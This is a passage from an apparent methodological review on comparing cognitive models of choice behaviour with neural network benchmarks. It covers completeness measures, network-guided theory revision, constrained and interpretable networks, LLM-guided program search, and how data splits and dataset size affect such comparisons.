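The opposite can happen too. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, then predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.25, the best existing theory 0.2492 and the best possible rule about 0.2441. All three numbers look alike, yet the theory achieves only 14% of the possible improvement. (The 14% is rough, because the theory's gain of 0.0008 is about as large as its standard error.)

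To estimate the best possible error, they used a lookup table, which predicts the average response to each distinct case. The table needs many observations of every case, and the coin data have enough, with more than 160 strings for each of the 128 possible openings. In a bandit task, trials hardly ever share a history. With two options and two outcomes, there are over a million possible histories after ten trials, so the researcher has to use a network instead of a table.

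A network used as the benchmark may itself miss patterns, because it has too little data, a poor design or bad training settings. As Fudenberg and colleagues note, a machine-learning benchmark gives only a lower bound on the predictive accuracy that is achievable. Completeness measured against a network is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If a small model predicts worse than the network and the difference isn't chance, the small model is missing some predictable structure, but both may be missing the same structure if they predict equally well.

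The ceiling also depends on the inputs. For the coin strings, a table that used only the number of heads so far achieved 59% of the improvement of the full table. A theory could therefore be fully complete when measured against the heads-only table and far from complete when measured against the full one. Variation that counts as noise in one experiment may be predictable in another that records more about the participant.

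High completeness also doesn't show that a theory is good, since a theory flexible enough to fit anything will score well. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) addresses a similar concern by changing the score itself. Its "probabilistic completeness" averages over the parameter values a theory allows instead of using the best ones, so a theory scores lower if many of its settings predict badly. A large network should be nearly complete but hardly restrictive, which makes it useful as a benchmark for theories but not much of a theory itself.

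### Using the network to revise the theory

Completeness measures how much a theory misses but doesn't identify what it misses. To find that, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) argues that researchers should look for the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from those of a well-trained network, because in a large dataset the choices that the theory got most wrong mostly reflect noise.

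Suppose someone will choose the left option with a true probability of 0.8, and the theory gives it 0.6. When the person goes left, the theory's error is 0.4, and when the person goes right it is 0.6. So the largest errors come from the trials on which the person happened to do the less likely thing. The average squared error is

$$\underbrace{(0.8-0.6)^2}_{\text{fault of the theory}} + \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.2}_{\text{noise}} = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$$

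and four-fifths of it is noise. If a network gives the left option 0.78, the difference between network and theory is 0.18 on every such trial, close to the theory's true error of 0.2. The method gets its name from the idea that a theory should regret only the errors it could have avoided. It works if the network's own errors are small compared with the noise. Since nobody can check this directly, the researchers took the network's lead over the theory as a sign that the dataset was large enough.

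They applied the method to about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare. Their network was feedforward, as these decisions don't form a sequence. The starting theory, which had 22 parameters, added up a value for each character and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of decisions, against 76.8% for the network.

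The theory's largest error against the raw data came from a dilemma in which 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. Only 11% to 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas, which suggests that the record was wrong, not the theory. The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In many of them, a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally, and the theory wrongly spared the animal because the two penalties together outweighed the person's value. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, and similar rules for age and other contrasts. After four rounds of revision, the theory also predicted 76.8%, and all its weights still had a plain meaning.

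They then tested three of the patterns they had found in preregistered experiments with new participants. In one, people spared criminals over a dog 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they spared other humans over a dog. The new data mostly confirmed the patterns, which is better evidence of missing structure than any score. The final tie between the theory and the network doesn't show that the theory is complete. A lookup table reached 80.4% on the same decisions. That figure is too optimistic because the researchers scored the table on the data they had used to build it, but some of the table's lead could come from structure that both the theory and the network lack.

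In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) train a 30-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on artificial data from a Bayesian model until it imitates that model. They then continue the training on human responses. Any improvement in this second stage comes from regularities that the Bayesian model lacks.

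One of the four tasks is the number game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden rule and judge which others belong. The hybrid beat the Bayesian model by 3,175 points of log-likelihood on held-out sets of numbers. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", whereas the hybrid, like the participants, leans towards "even numbers". In general, people preferred simpler rules than the Bayesian model predicted.

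The researchers also refitted the Bayesian model with over 500,000 free parameters, giving every rule its own prior probability and its own probability of producing each number. This recovered about 82% of the hybrid's lead. The refit therefore showed, as the lead alone could not, that most of the original model's shortfall came from its assumptions about which rules are likely and what numbers they produce, rather than from the idea that people weigh up rules by Bayesian inference.

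Lake and colleagues also show why a network gives only a lower bound on how much a model could improve. They trained the same network on human responses alone, without the Bayesian stage, and it scored worst in all four tasks. In the number game it scored 133 points below the Bayesian model. A researcher who had tried only this network would have concluded that the Bayesian model could not be improved, when an improvement of at least 3,175 points was possible.

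### A noisy participant or a wrong model

The same reasoning can apply to one person at a time. If Q-learning predicts someone badly, that person may choose erratically or may follow a different strategy. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* (Ger, Shahar and Shahar, 2024) separates these two explanations by comparing the model's predictions with a network's. If the network predicts better, Q-learning is probably the wrong model for that person, but if it predicts just as badly, the person probably chooses erratically.

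They tested this on 300 artificial agents in the two-stage task, 100 for each of three strategies. One type of agent learned from rewards and planned ahead, another repeated past choices out of habit, and the third alternated between two fixed biases towards one hand. The researchers then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of these strategies and had to decide which agents that strategy described. The decision was correct for 86% of agents when the laboratory's model was compared with a five-unit GRU, and for 70% when it was compared with a logistic regression. However, the researchers had first trained the GRU on other agents that used the same three strategies. Real participants may use strategies that no network has been trained on, so the 86% is probably optimistic.

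Their other measure is the point at which further training stops improving a network's predictions on separate data. This point came sooner for noisier agents, and its correlation with noise ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 in absolute value across the three strategies. The stopping point also depends on the number of trials, the size of the network and the training settings, so it is only useful for ranking people whose data and networks are alike.

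Ger and colleagues then analysed data from 54 people aged 14 to 24 who had done the two-stage task three times. A standard cognitive model predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores less well. The GRU predicted better than the cognitive model overall, but its advantage was no larger for people with lower scores. Its training also stopped earlier for them, after an average of 227 rounds compared with 333 for the others. The researchers tentatively conclude that the cognitive model did worse for these participants because their choices were noisier, not because the model suited them less.

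Both results support the same conclusion, but the sample is small and the sessions were months apart. Somebody who changed strategy between sessions would appear noisy when a network was trained on one session and tested on another. The GRU might also have missed a strategy that was more common among people with lower scores, and that failure would look exactly like noise.

### What stays unpredictable in the Horizon Task

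*Random Exploration is Random*, by Luo, Xiong and colleagues, is the largest recent study of whether apparent randomness disappears when the model is flexible enough. It combines data from 1,392 people who played 169,376 games of the Horizon Task, in which players choose between two slot machines. The first four plays of each game are forced, so the experimenter controls what the player knows. The player then makes either one free choice or six. With six, trying the less familiar machine is worthwhile because the player can use what they learn in later choices.

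People's first free choices are more variable in long games, where six free choices remain, than in short ones. Cognitive models represent this variability as random exploration, a deliberate increase in noise. It could also be a pattern too complicated for those models to capture. If so, flexible networks should improve on their predictions most in the long games, narrowing the difference in predictability between long and short games.

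The baseline was a logistic regression with three parameters: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a preference for one side and a noise level. The researchers compared it with seven network designs, four of them recurrent. The accuracies below are for the first free choice, averaged over the designs in each analysis.

| Model | One free choice | Six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one fit for everybody | 0.807 | 0.732 |
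| Networks without participant identity | 0.811 | 0.731 |
| Logistic regression, one fit per person | 0.799 | 0.737 |
| Networks with participant identity | 0.819 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression, first games only | 0.881 | 0.767 |
| Networks, first games only | 0.828 | 0.753 |
| Recurrent networks with earlier games | 0.784 | 0.730 |

Without information about who was playing, the networks nearly tied with the logistic regression. Once they received each participant's identity, they led by about two percentage points in both kinds of game. The lead looks much larger on NLL. The logistic regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.217, while even the weakest network, the very small GRU mentioned earlier, had 0.312. The best network used self-attention, the mechanism in transformers, and reached 0.385. The best recurrent network, an LSTM, reached 0.382. When two models share the same null model, completeness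 in terms of NLL is the ratio of their pseudo-R² values, so this logistic regression is at most $0.217/0.385$, or 56%, complete.

That figure depends on how the researchers fitted the baseline. The 0.217 appears to come from separate fits for each person, since Luo and colleagues say that both sides of this comparison predict at the individual level, but their table of scores doesn't label the fit. Separate fits would leave each logistic regression with about 49 training choices on average. Estimates from so few choices can easily be overconfident, which would hurt the NLL more than the accuracy. In the short games, the separate fits were even less accurate than the single fit for everybody. But the networks could use what they had learned from other participants. Part of the lead may therefore reflect a poor way of estimating individual differences, and a logistic regression that also pooled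 information across people might recover some of it without any new psychological mechanism.

Long games stayed harder to predict than short ones under every network. The difference in accuracy was 7.5 points for the pooled logistic regression and 8.0 for the corresponding networks. It was 6.1 points when the regression was fitted to each person separately and 6.0 for networks given each participant's identity. In the longer games, choices became more predictable as fewer choices remained, which fits the idea that people explore less when they have less time to use what they find.

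The analysis of first games alone is weak evidence that the networks recovered some structure in the long games. Luo and colleagues take it as a hint of this because the difference shrank from 11.3 to 7.5 points. But the networks were less accurate than the logistic regression in both kinds of game, and the difference shrank only because their accuracy fell further below the regression's in the short ones. The test set was also small, since one game per person would have left only about 139 games.

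The researchers also let the recurrent networks carry information over from earlier games, and the difference remained at 5.4 points. These networks predicted worse than the ones without any history, although a well-trained network could have ignored the extra information. They received only the forced plays of earlier games, not the person's free choices, so they could not have detected a tendency to repeat or avoid one's own recent choices.

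The evidence therefore counts against the idea that the extra variability is a complicated response to the four forced plays, but it is less informative about influences from outside the game. Luo and colleagues accept that attention, arousal or fidgeting could drive choices in ways that no model of these data could detect, and that the remaining difference doesn't by itself prove that the choices are random. They also didn't examine what the networks had learned. The networks' lead suggests that the logistic regression leaves something out, but nobody has yet identified what it is.

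## The case for constraining a network until it can be read

When a network predicts better than a small model, a researcher can look for the reason by gradually turning one into the other. The researcher adds flexible parts to the small model or restrictions to the network, one at a time, and uses the held-out score to see which changes matter. On this third view of the comparison, the researcher constrains a flexible model until a person can read it, stopping when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one.

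Some researchers make a network easier to read by fixing what information each part of it receives. Others limit the number of units, penalize the model for the information it uses, or require the model to be a short computer program. The version that matches an unconstrained network's accuracy is often not the most readable one.

### Replacing Q-learning one part at a time

Eckstein and colleagues built a series of models between their best Q-learning model and an unrestricted recurrent network. They fitted every model to 690 of their 862 participants, used 86 others to choose settings such as the number of hidden units, and scored the models on the remaining 86.

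The Q-learning model, called Best RL (reinforcement learning), has a reward module that updates the values and an action module that handles perseveration. The model adds their outputs before the softmax.

RL-ANN keeps this layout but replaces both equations with small neural networks. The reward network receives the same two numbers as the Q-learning equation, the reward and the chosen option's old value, but it can combine them in any way. It could learn that a rise from 80 to 90 points matters less than a rise from 10 to 20. It doesn't receive the chosen option's identity or the other options' values.

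Context-ANN adds the values of all four options to the inputs, so the effect of a 50-point reward can depend on whether the other options usually give 10 points or 90. The action network gets the equivalent information about recent choices.

Memory-ANN separates memory from value. In the previous models, the values drive the next choice and are also the only record of past rewards. In Memory-ANN, the reward network carries a hidden state from trial to trial. The new value of the chosen option depends on the latest reward and this hidden state, which affects choices only through the values. The action network has a separate hidden state.

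| Model | What sets the new value of the chosen option | Likelihood per trial | Approximate NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best RL | A fixed formula using the reward and the option's old value | 60.6% | 0.50 |
| RL-ANN | A network using the same two numbers | 60.8% | 0.50 |
| Context-ANN | A network that also uses the values of all four options | 65.4% | 0.42 |
| Memory-ANN | A network using the reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% | 0.38 |
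| Unrestricted RNN | No separate values; one network processes everything together | 68.3% | 0.38 |

These likelihoods are the figures that the paper calls predictive accuracy. Guessing would score 25%.

RL-ANN gained almost nothing from its extra freedom, which narrows down what Q-learning is missing. If Q-learning combined rewards and old values by the wrong formula, RL-ANN could have learned a better one. Instead it learned nearly the same formula, which is almost linear in both inputs. A modeller working by hand would have to test such formulas one at a time, whereas this comparison covers the whole class at once. The problem therefore seems to be what the model stores, since RL-ANN, like Q-learning, keeps only one value per option. The difference of 0.2 points is within the statistical error, but either way RL-ANN recovers very little of the network's 7.7-point lead.

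Context-ANN recovers 4.8 of those points, and Memory-ANN recovers all of them even though it doesn't receive the values of the other options. Some of Context-ANN's gain may therefore have come from using those values as a rough record of recent rewards, rather than from comparing the options.

Memory-ANN still has several constraints that the unrestricted network lacks. It applies the same update whichever option the person chose, and the values of the other options decay at a constant rate. The reward network receives no information about choices, the action network receives none about rewards, and the model adds their outputs. Eckstein and colleagues found no constraint whose removal improved prediction. The constraints therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on these data, although a tie between two averages does not rule out a small difference.

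*Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) models mice learning a new task by combining a network for the learning rule with a readable decision rule. This model, too, needed memory, because an ordinary network can base each update only on the current trial. The researchers therefore added a recurrent network, which lets updates depend on earlier trials as well. Their methods predicted held-out data significantly better than existing approaches.

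### What a person can read in Memory-ANN

To find out what the reward network had learned, Eckstein and colleagues fed it a range of rewards and hidden states and recorded the values it returned. Larger rewards produced larger values, along an S-shaped curve. The network doesn't receive an option's old value, so it can't compute a prediction error for that option. An option's value is in effect a rating of the last reward it gave, on a scale that changes with the hidden state.

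They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden state varies most. The main direction, which they call reward sensitivity, controls how steep the curve is. When sensitivity is high, people tend to repeat a choice after a large reward and abandon it after a small one. When it is low, reward size matters less. Sensitivity rises slightly after large rewards and falls slightly after small ones. It also correlated with people's response times, which the researchers had not used in training. Some of the other directions reflect only the last few rewards, and others reflect the whole history.

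This is a psychological account that someone could dispute, but it doesn't describe the whole network. Memory-ANN is larger than the network it ties with. With 32 hidden units in each module, it has over 2,300 parameters and 64 hidden-state numbers, while an unrestricted network of the same width has roughly 1,350 and 32. Its readability comes from restrictions on what information each module receives. For example, the reward network can't respond to which option the person chose, because it never receives that information.

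"Reward sensitivity" is less certain. It summarises only one of many directions in a hidden state, so it could be incomplete, like the after-the-fact explanations Rudin criticises. One way to check is to write the summary as a few equations and score them on held-out data.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues instead limited the number of units, which leaves much less to summarise. They fitted GRUs to individual animals in three tasks: reversal learning, a two-stage task, and a harder two-stage task in which the link between choices and second states also reverses occasionally. They divided each animal's trials into ten consecutive parts, then fitted the network and chose its settings on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing.

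Networks with two units gave the best predictions for the monkeys in reversal learning, and networks with four units gave the best predictions for the mice in the harder two-stage task. For the rats in the ordinary two-stage task, a two-unit network did not do significantly worse than the best network. In each task, a GRU with a given number of units beat all the 30-odd cognitive models with the same number of dynamical variables. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of these improvements were modest.

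A one-unit network is simple enough to draw completely. For two options, its state corresponds to a single number, the log odds of choosing the first:

$$L_t = \ln\frac{p_t(1)}{p_t(2)}$$

A phase portrait plots the change in $L$ after each trial against $L$ before it. In reversal learning, the points fall on four curves, one for each combination of choice and reward. The animal's preference moves towards the first option where a curve is above zero, moves towards the second where it is below zero, and does not change where it crosses zero.

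Suppose that after a reward from the first option, $L$ moves 30% of the way towards 2. The change is then a straight line in $L$, $0.6 - 0.3L$. For an indifferent animal, $L$ rises from 0 to 0.6, and the probability of choosing the first option rises from 0.50 to 0.65. For an animal at $L = -2$, which chooses the first option 12% of the time, $L$ rises by twice as much. At $L = 2$, where the animal chooses the first option 88% of the time, a further reward changes nothing. The steepness of the line gives the learning rate, and the point where the line crosses zero gives the value that $L$ would approach with repeated rewards.

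Phase portraits can also distinguish between theories. In Q-learning, a reward from a disfavoured option is a large surprise and causes a large change. A Bayesian learner who is nearly certain that the other option is better should change its belief only slightly. Suppose one option pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and ignore the chance of a reversal. A learner who is 50% sure that the first option is better should drop to 30% after a reward from the second, but one who is 95% sure should drop only to 89%. A Bayesian learner should also treat a failure on one option exactly like a reward from the other, so the curves for those two events should coincide.

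The portrait of one monkey's network looked more like Q-learning. Surprising rewards caused large changes, failures moved the preference towards indifference, and the curves did not coincide. But they were not straight, so the learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference. Repeated rewards also led to a stronger preference for one option than for the other. None of the cognitive models had either feature.

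With two units, the portrait becomes a map of arrows showing how the pair of values moves after each kind of trial. For a monkey in reversal learning, this map revealed a pattern that Ji-An and colleagues call drift-to-the-other. In Q-learning, a failure pulls the value of the chosen option towards zero. In the network, it pulled that value towards the value of the other option. For an unrewarded choice $a$ and an alternative $b$, one can write this as

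$$Q_{t+1}(a) = Q_t(a) + \kappa\,[\,Q_t(b) - Q_t(a)\,]$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of the drift. In the earlier worked example, a single failure reversed the preference, because Q-learning lowered the chosen option's value from 0.65 to 0.455, below the other option's 0.5. With drift-to-the-other and $\kappa = 0.3$, the value falls only to 0.605, and the probability of repeating the choice is 0.63 instead of 0.44. Further failures would wear the preference down but never reverse it. Only a reward from the other option could do that.

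When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to Q-learning, the revised model predicted better than versions in which values drift to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit GRU. This is perhaps the best example of what constraining a network can achieve. The researchers found a rule in the network and wrote it as an equation, and the resulting small model missed so little that the network is hardly needed to describe this animal.

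They found another unexpected pattern in the two-stage tasks. When a choice led to its less common state and a reward, some rats and mice moved towards indifference instead of forming a stronger preference. The effect was stronger in animals that performed better (correlation 0.62).

The method gets harder to apply as behaviour gets more complicated. In three human tasks, the best small networks had 5 to 20 units, even after Ji-An and colleagues trained them to imitate a larger network fitted to all participants. Twenty dimensions are too many to plot, so the researchers approximated each network's updates with a linear regression. The coefficients are readable, but they are again a summary that may leave something out.

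### Putting a price on information

The disentangled network of Miller and colleagues doesn't fix the number of variables in advance. The penalty on information determines how many of its five variables stay in use. Every signal that passes from one trial to the next, or into the update rule for a variable, goes through a noisy channel. The channel multiplies the signal $z$ by a learned number $m$ and adds noise with a learned variance $\sigma$. The cost of sending the signal is

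$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma + m^2 z^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma\right)$$

which measures how far the output is from pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the channel transmits nothing and costs nothing. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, a signal of 1 gets through almost intact at a cost of about 2.3.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus these penalties multiplied by a weight, $\lambda$ (Miller and colleagues call it $\beta$). At $\lambda = 0.003$, keeping the channel in the example open adds about 0.007 per trial to the total loss, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the NLL by more than that. At $\lambda = 0.03$ the threshold is ten times higher. The researcher can therefore produce a series of models from the same data, from very simple to fairly complicated, by changing only $\lambda$.

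Miller and colleagues first tried this on artificial agents whose rules they knew. After training on 500,000 choices by a Q-learning agent, the network had closed three of its five variables. The other two closely followed the agent's two Q-values, and each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding option. A different agent kept a running average of all rewards and a separate preference between the options, and the network recovered that structure too.

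They then fitted the network to data from 20 rats in a two-option drifting bandit. On held-out sessions, they compared it with an LSTM and with the best cognitive model for these data, which had taken a long effort to build by hand. With $\lambda = 0.003$ the network predicted about as well as the cognitive model. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it did slightly better than that model and about as well as the LSTM.

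To show what the networks had learned, they drew the update rules for one rat at three settings. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the network used a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat choices. At 0.01, a second, slower variable tracked only past choices. At 0.003, a third, very slow variable altered how the other two were updated. The series is easy to follow, but it does not include $\lambda = 0.001$, the setting that matched the LSTM. The published examples therefore show that the method can produce readable models and accurate ones, but not that any one network was both.

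### Searching for short programs

A different kind of constraint requires the model to be a computer program that a person could have written. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced FunSearch, a method for problems where good solutions are hard to find but easy to score. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted it to choice data. A language model proposes changes to a program that predicts choices, the computer fits the program's parameters and scores it, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best handmade models.

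They did not match recurrent networks, according to *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026). This partly overlapping team used AlphaEvolve, a stronger search method, on five datasets. The programs are differentiable, and the researchers at first searched only for accuracy. The table gives the results in percentage points of likelihood per trial, averaged over three search runs.

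| Dataset | Lead over the best handmade model | Difference from a GRU |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | 0.50 | Not significant |
| Flies, two options | 0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three options | 0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-stage task | 1.4 | +0.17 |

The programs did about as well as the GRUs overall. Their lead over the GRU in the monkey data means little, since the GRU did worse there than the handmade model, probably because it had too little data. In the human data, where the handmade model had the most room for improvement, the GRU outperformed the programs by nearly a point.

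But these programs were very hard to read. One of them defined 20 state variables, several of which did nearly the same job. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs, with a minimum score that no program could fall below. They measured complexity by Halstead effort, a standard formula from software engineering:

$$E = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}\cdot (N_1+N_2)\,\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2)$$

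Here $N_1$ is the number of operators in the program, such as plus signs, and $N_2$ is the number of variables and constants, while $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the same counts without repeats. Ignoring brackets, the Q-learning update has an effort of about 84, compared with about 2 for a rule that replaces the old value with the latest reward.

The researchers set the minimum at 50%, 75% or 90% of the way from the handmade model's score to the best program's score. They could readily understand programs from the 50% search and, with moderate effort, those from the 75% search, but often could not fully understand those from the 90% search. On average, the simplest programs needed 59% of the effort of the handmade models, and most still predicted better. Yet in the human data, a program that kept half of the 5.8-point lead would be nearly four points behind the GRU. *Discovering Differences in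 Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) makes the same compromise, interpreting the simplest programs that fit well rather than the ones that fit best.

Even readable code can be misread. Kasenberg and colleagues examined programs for this task, using human data that appear to be those of Eckstein and colleagues. At first, the programs seemed to change the chosen option's value by a prediction error, as in Q-learning. Kasenberg and colleagues then deleted or simplified one operation at a time, rescored the program each time, and found that the old value was unnecessary, because the program could just overwrite it with the latest reward. Memory-ANN works in a similar way, so two quite different methods both indicate that people's choices in this task don't depend on a running average for each option.

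In the same programs, the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. So a large reward three trials ago should make switching more attractive now, even if it came from the current option, because that option's value no longer reflects it. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the choices, and Q-learning does not predict it. The choices came from the dataset they had used for the search, so new data would be a stronger test.

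In a similar four-option task with other participants, however, Ji-An and colleagues' regressions suggest that rewards sometimes *lower* the values of unchosen options. The two teams define value differently, so their results may not contradict each other, but the difference shows how much an interpretation can depend on the method. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) raises the further concern that searches guided by a language model inherit biases from the model's training data. A model trained on decades of papers about Q-learning is likely to propose something that resembles Q-learning.

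### One constrained model for 137 experiments

The models discussed so far each describe a single task. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) fitted one constrained model to 137 experiments, ranging from bandit tasks to grammar judgements, using 7,036,442 choices for training. The model, CORE (contextual retrieval and encoding), has 452,608 parameters and takes as input a written transcript of each session, including the instructions, feedback and the participant's earlier responses.

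CORE converts the transcript into phonemes, the sounds that make up speech, and represents each phoneme by 128 numbers. These pass through six layers of memory. Each memory is a matrix $H$ that stores values under keys, rather as a dictionary stores definitions under words. At each step, with input $x_t$ and key $k_t$, the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
v_t &= x_t - H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\,k_t\\
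H_t &= H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}
\end{aligned}$$

The forgetting factors $\alpha_t$ shrink what is already in the memory. The prediction error $v_t$ is the difference between the input and what the memory returns for the current key. The learning rates $\beta_t$ set how much of that error the memory stores. CORE reads from the memory by multiplying the matrix by a query, which retrieves the values stored under similar keys.

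Q-learning is the special case in which the key is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, the input is the reward, and there is no forgetting. The memory then returns the chosen option's value, and the update becomes $Q + \beta(r - Q)$. In CORE, the keys, learning rates and forgetting factors depend on the current input through learned weights, much as the gates of a GRU do.

Binz and Schulz compared CORE with a transformer of the same depth and width, and with Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on human behaviour in psychology experiments. Centaur has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as CORE and had already outperformed cognitive models designed for single tasks. The test set contained 597,873 choices from held-out sessions.

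| Model | Total NLL | NLL per choice | Likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.439 | 0.645 |
| Matched transformer | 329,043 | 0.550 | 0.577 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.651 | 0.522 |

CORE predicted better than the transformer in all 62 studies the experiments came from, and better than Centaur in 47. The comparison with the transformer was not exactly matched, because the transformer received pieces of written words instead of phonemes. This difference explains only a little of CORE's lead. When Binz and Schulz gave CORE word pieces too, its total NLL rose by 7,014, about a tenth of that lead.

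These results show that a constrained model can beat two flexible ones, but the constraints may still have reduced its accuracy. Eckstein and colleagues could identify where accuracy stopped rising because each of their models relaxed the one before it. Binz and Schulz only removed parts from CORE. They did not test a version with the same memories and fewer restrictions, which might predict better still.

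The parts they removed also differed greatly in importance. Using one layer instead of six raised the NLL per choice by 0.165, which made CORE worse than the transformer. Removing forgetting raised it by 0.023. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors raised it by only 0.007, although prediction errors are central to many theories of learning. CORE's accuracy therefore depends mostly on having several layers. Binz and Schulz connect this to the idea that the mind represents things at several levels, but almost every modern neural network also has several layers.

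They state that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". The equations show that CORE stores everything it retains from a session in fading associative memories, and that each new entry corrects an error, but nobody can tell from the weights why a particular phrase leads to fast forgetting. The memories hold 24,576 numbers in total, and CORE updates them with every phoneme.

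CORE's psychological names are also looser than Memory-ANN's. The input to Memory-ANN's reward network is the number of points the participant won, so "reward sensitivity" describes a response to something in the experiment. CORE's prediction error concerns the 128 numbers that stand for a phoneme in the first layer, and numbers with no assigned meaning in higher layers. The error might correspond to a participant's surprise at a reward, but the equation doesn't guarantee that.

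Binz and Schulz looked for such correspondences by recording learning rates while CORE made its own choices in simulated experiments. They analysed 17 experiments made up of separate games, each with new payoffs or a new rule to learn. In the fifth layer, learning rates fell on average during a game in 89 of 128 dimensions, as one would expect of a Bayesian learner, who gives less weight to new evidence as knowledge accumulates. But about 64 would have fallen by chance, and the dimension the paper plots has the largest consistent change. The result suggests that some of CORE's learning rates behave like those in psychological theories, but many do not.

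Binz and Schulz describe CORE as an intermediate step between cognitive models and black boxes. They hope to replace its learned transformations with principles that have independent support. For now, a psychologist who disagrees with how CORE handles forgetting in one experiment can't point to an equation for that experiment and correct it the way Ji-An and colleagues corrected Q-learning.

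## Whether both models had a fair chance

Each of the three views assumes that the two scores reflect the models themselves. But a tie or a lead can also come from how much data the researchers had, how they divided it, or how much work they put into each model.

### How much data a network needs

In the animal datasets of Ji-An and colleagues, recurrent networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to predict better than the cognitive models. With fewer trials, the networks' scores worsened quickly. The cognitive models needed less data, but their scores stopped improving sooner.

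The network scores below the simpler model when there are few trials and overtakes it as trials are added, tying with it at some point along the way. Many human experiments have too few trials to reach that point. The three human datasets that Ji-An and colleagues used have 150 to 200 trials per participant, of which 110 to 150 remain for fitting after some are set aside for validation and testing. For a network with 46 weights, that is about three choices per weight. A tie on 200 trials may mean that the person's behaviour is simple, or only that the network had too little data to learn anything more complicated.

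A network trained on too little data can still make predictions that look reasonable. Its validation score soon stops improving, so training ends early, and the network tends to make cautious predictions that resemble those of a simple model.

Ji-An and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed from each subject with a method known as knowledge distillation. They first train a "teacher", a GRU with 20 units, on the choices of many subjects. The teacher also receives each subject's identity, which it converts into a short list of learned numbers, an embedding, so that it can make different predictions for different subjects. They then train a small "student" network on one subject's trials. The student's target on each trial is the teacher's probability for each option, not the choice the subject made, and the loss per trial is

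$$-\sum_a p_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(a)$$

A single choice contains little information about the probability behind it. If a mouse goes left with probability 0.7, a network trained on its choices is given only a left or a right on each trial, and needs many similar trials to estimate that probability. The student is given the teacher's estimate, which is close to 0.7 on every such trial if the teacher has learned it from the other mice.

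Ji-An and colleagues tested this on one representative mouse in the transition-reversal two-stage task. The student needed only 350 of the mouse's trials to predict better than the best cognitive model of equal dimensionality, while a network trained on the mouse's choices alone needed 3,000. However, the student's teacher had also learned from the other 16 mice, and the whole dataset has 230,237 trials. Ji-An and colleagues appear to have fitted the cognitive model only to this mouse, so some of the student's lead may come from the extra data rather than its flexibility.

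### Three ways to hold out data

The most obvious way to split the data is by time, fitting the models to the early trials and testing them on the later ones. This tests whether a model can forecast, but people learn and get tired during a session, so both models may do badly because the person has changed. Ji-An and colleagues avoided this split in their human data for that reason.

Ji-An and colleagues used an interspersed split, assigning about 75% of each participant's trials at random to fitting and dividing the rest between validation and testing. The model reads the whole sequence in order, but only the fitting trials count towards the training loss. If trial 3 is a test trial, its choice is still an input when the model learns to predict trial 4. They argue that this does not leak test choices into training, because the model is never trained to predict the choice on trial 3 from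 earlier trials, which is what the test measures. They also found no leakage when they tried the method on artificial choices.

Even so, an interspersed split is an easier test than forecasting. Every test trial has trials used for fitting close by on both sides, so a flexible model could learn a temporary habit from them and use it to predict the test trial. The score measures how well a model fills gaps in a record, and the model may be less accurate at predicting the same person's behaviour next week.

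A third option is to test on new participants, as Eckstein and colleagues did. This shows whether a model describes people in general. Testing this way can favour the network because it may adjust to a new person from their early choices, as in Dezfouli and colleagues' study. Information leaks if the same person appears in both the training and test data, for example because they took part twice under different labels.

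### One network for everybody, one cognitive model per person

Researchers often fit one network to all participants but a separate cognitive model to each. The network then has the advantage of far more data, while the cognitive model has the advantage of parameters fitted to the individual. It is hard to tell from the final scores which advantage matters more.

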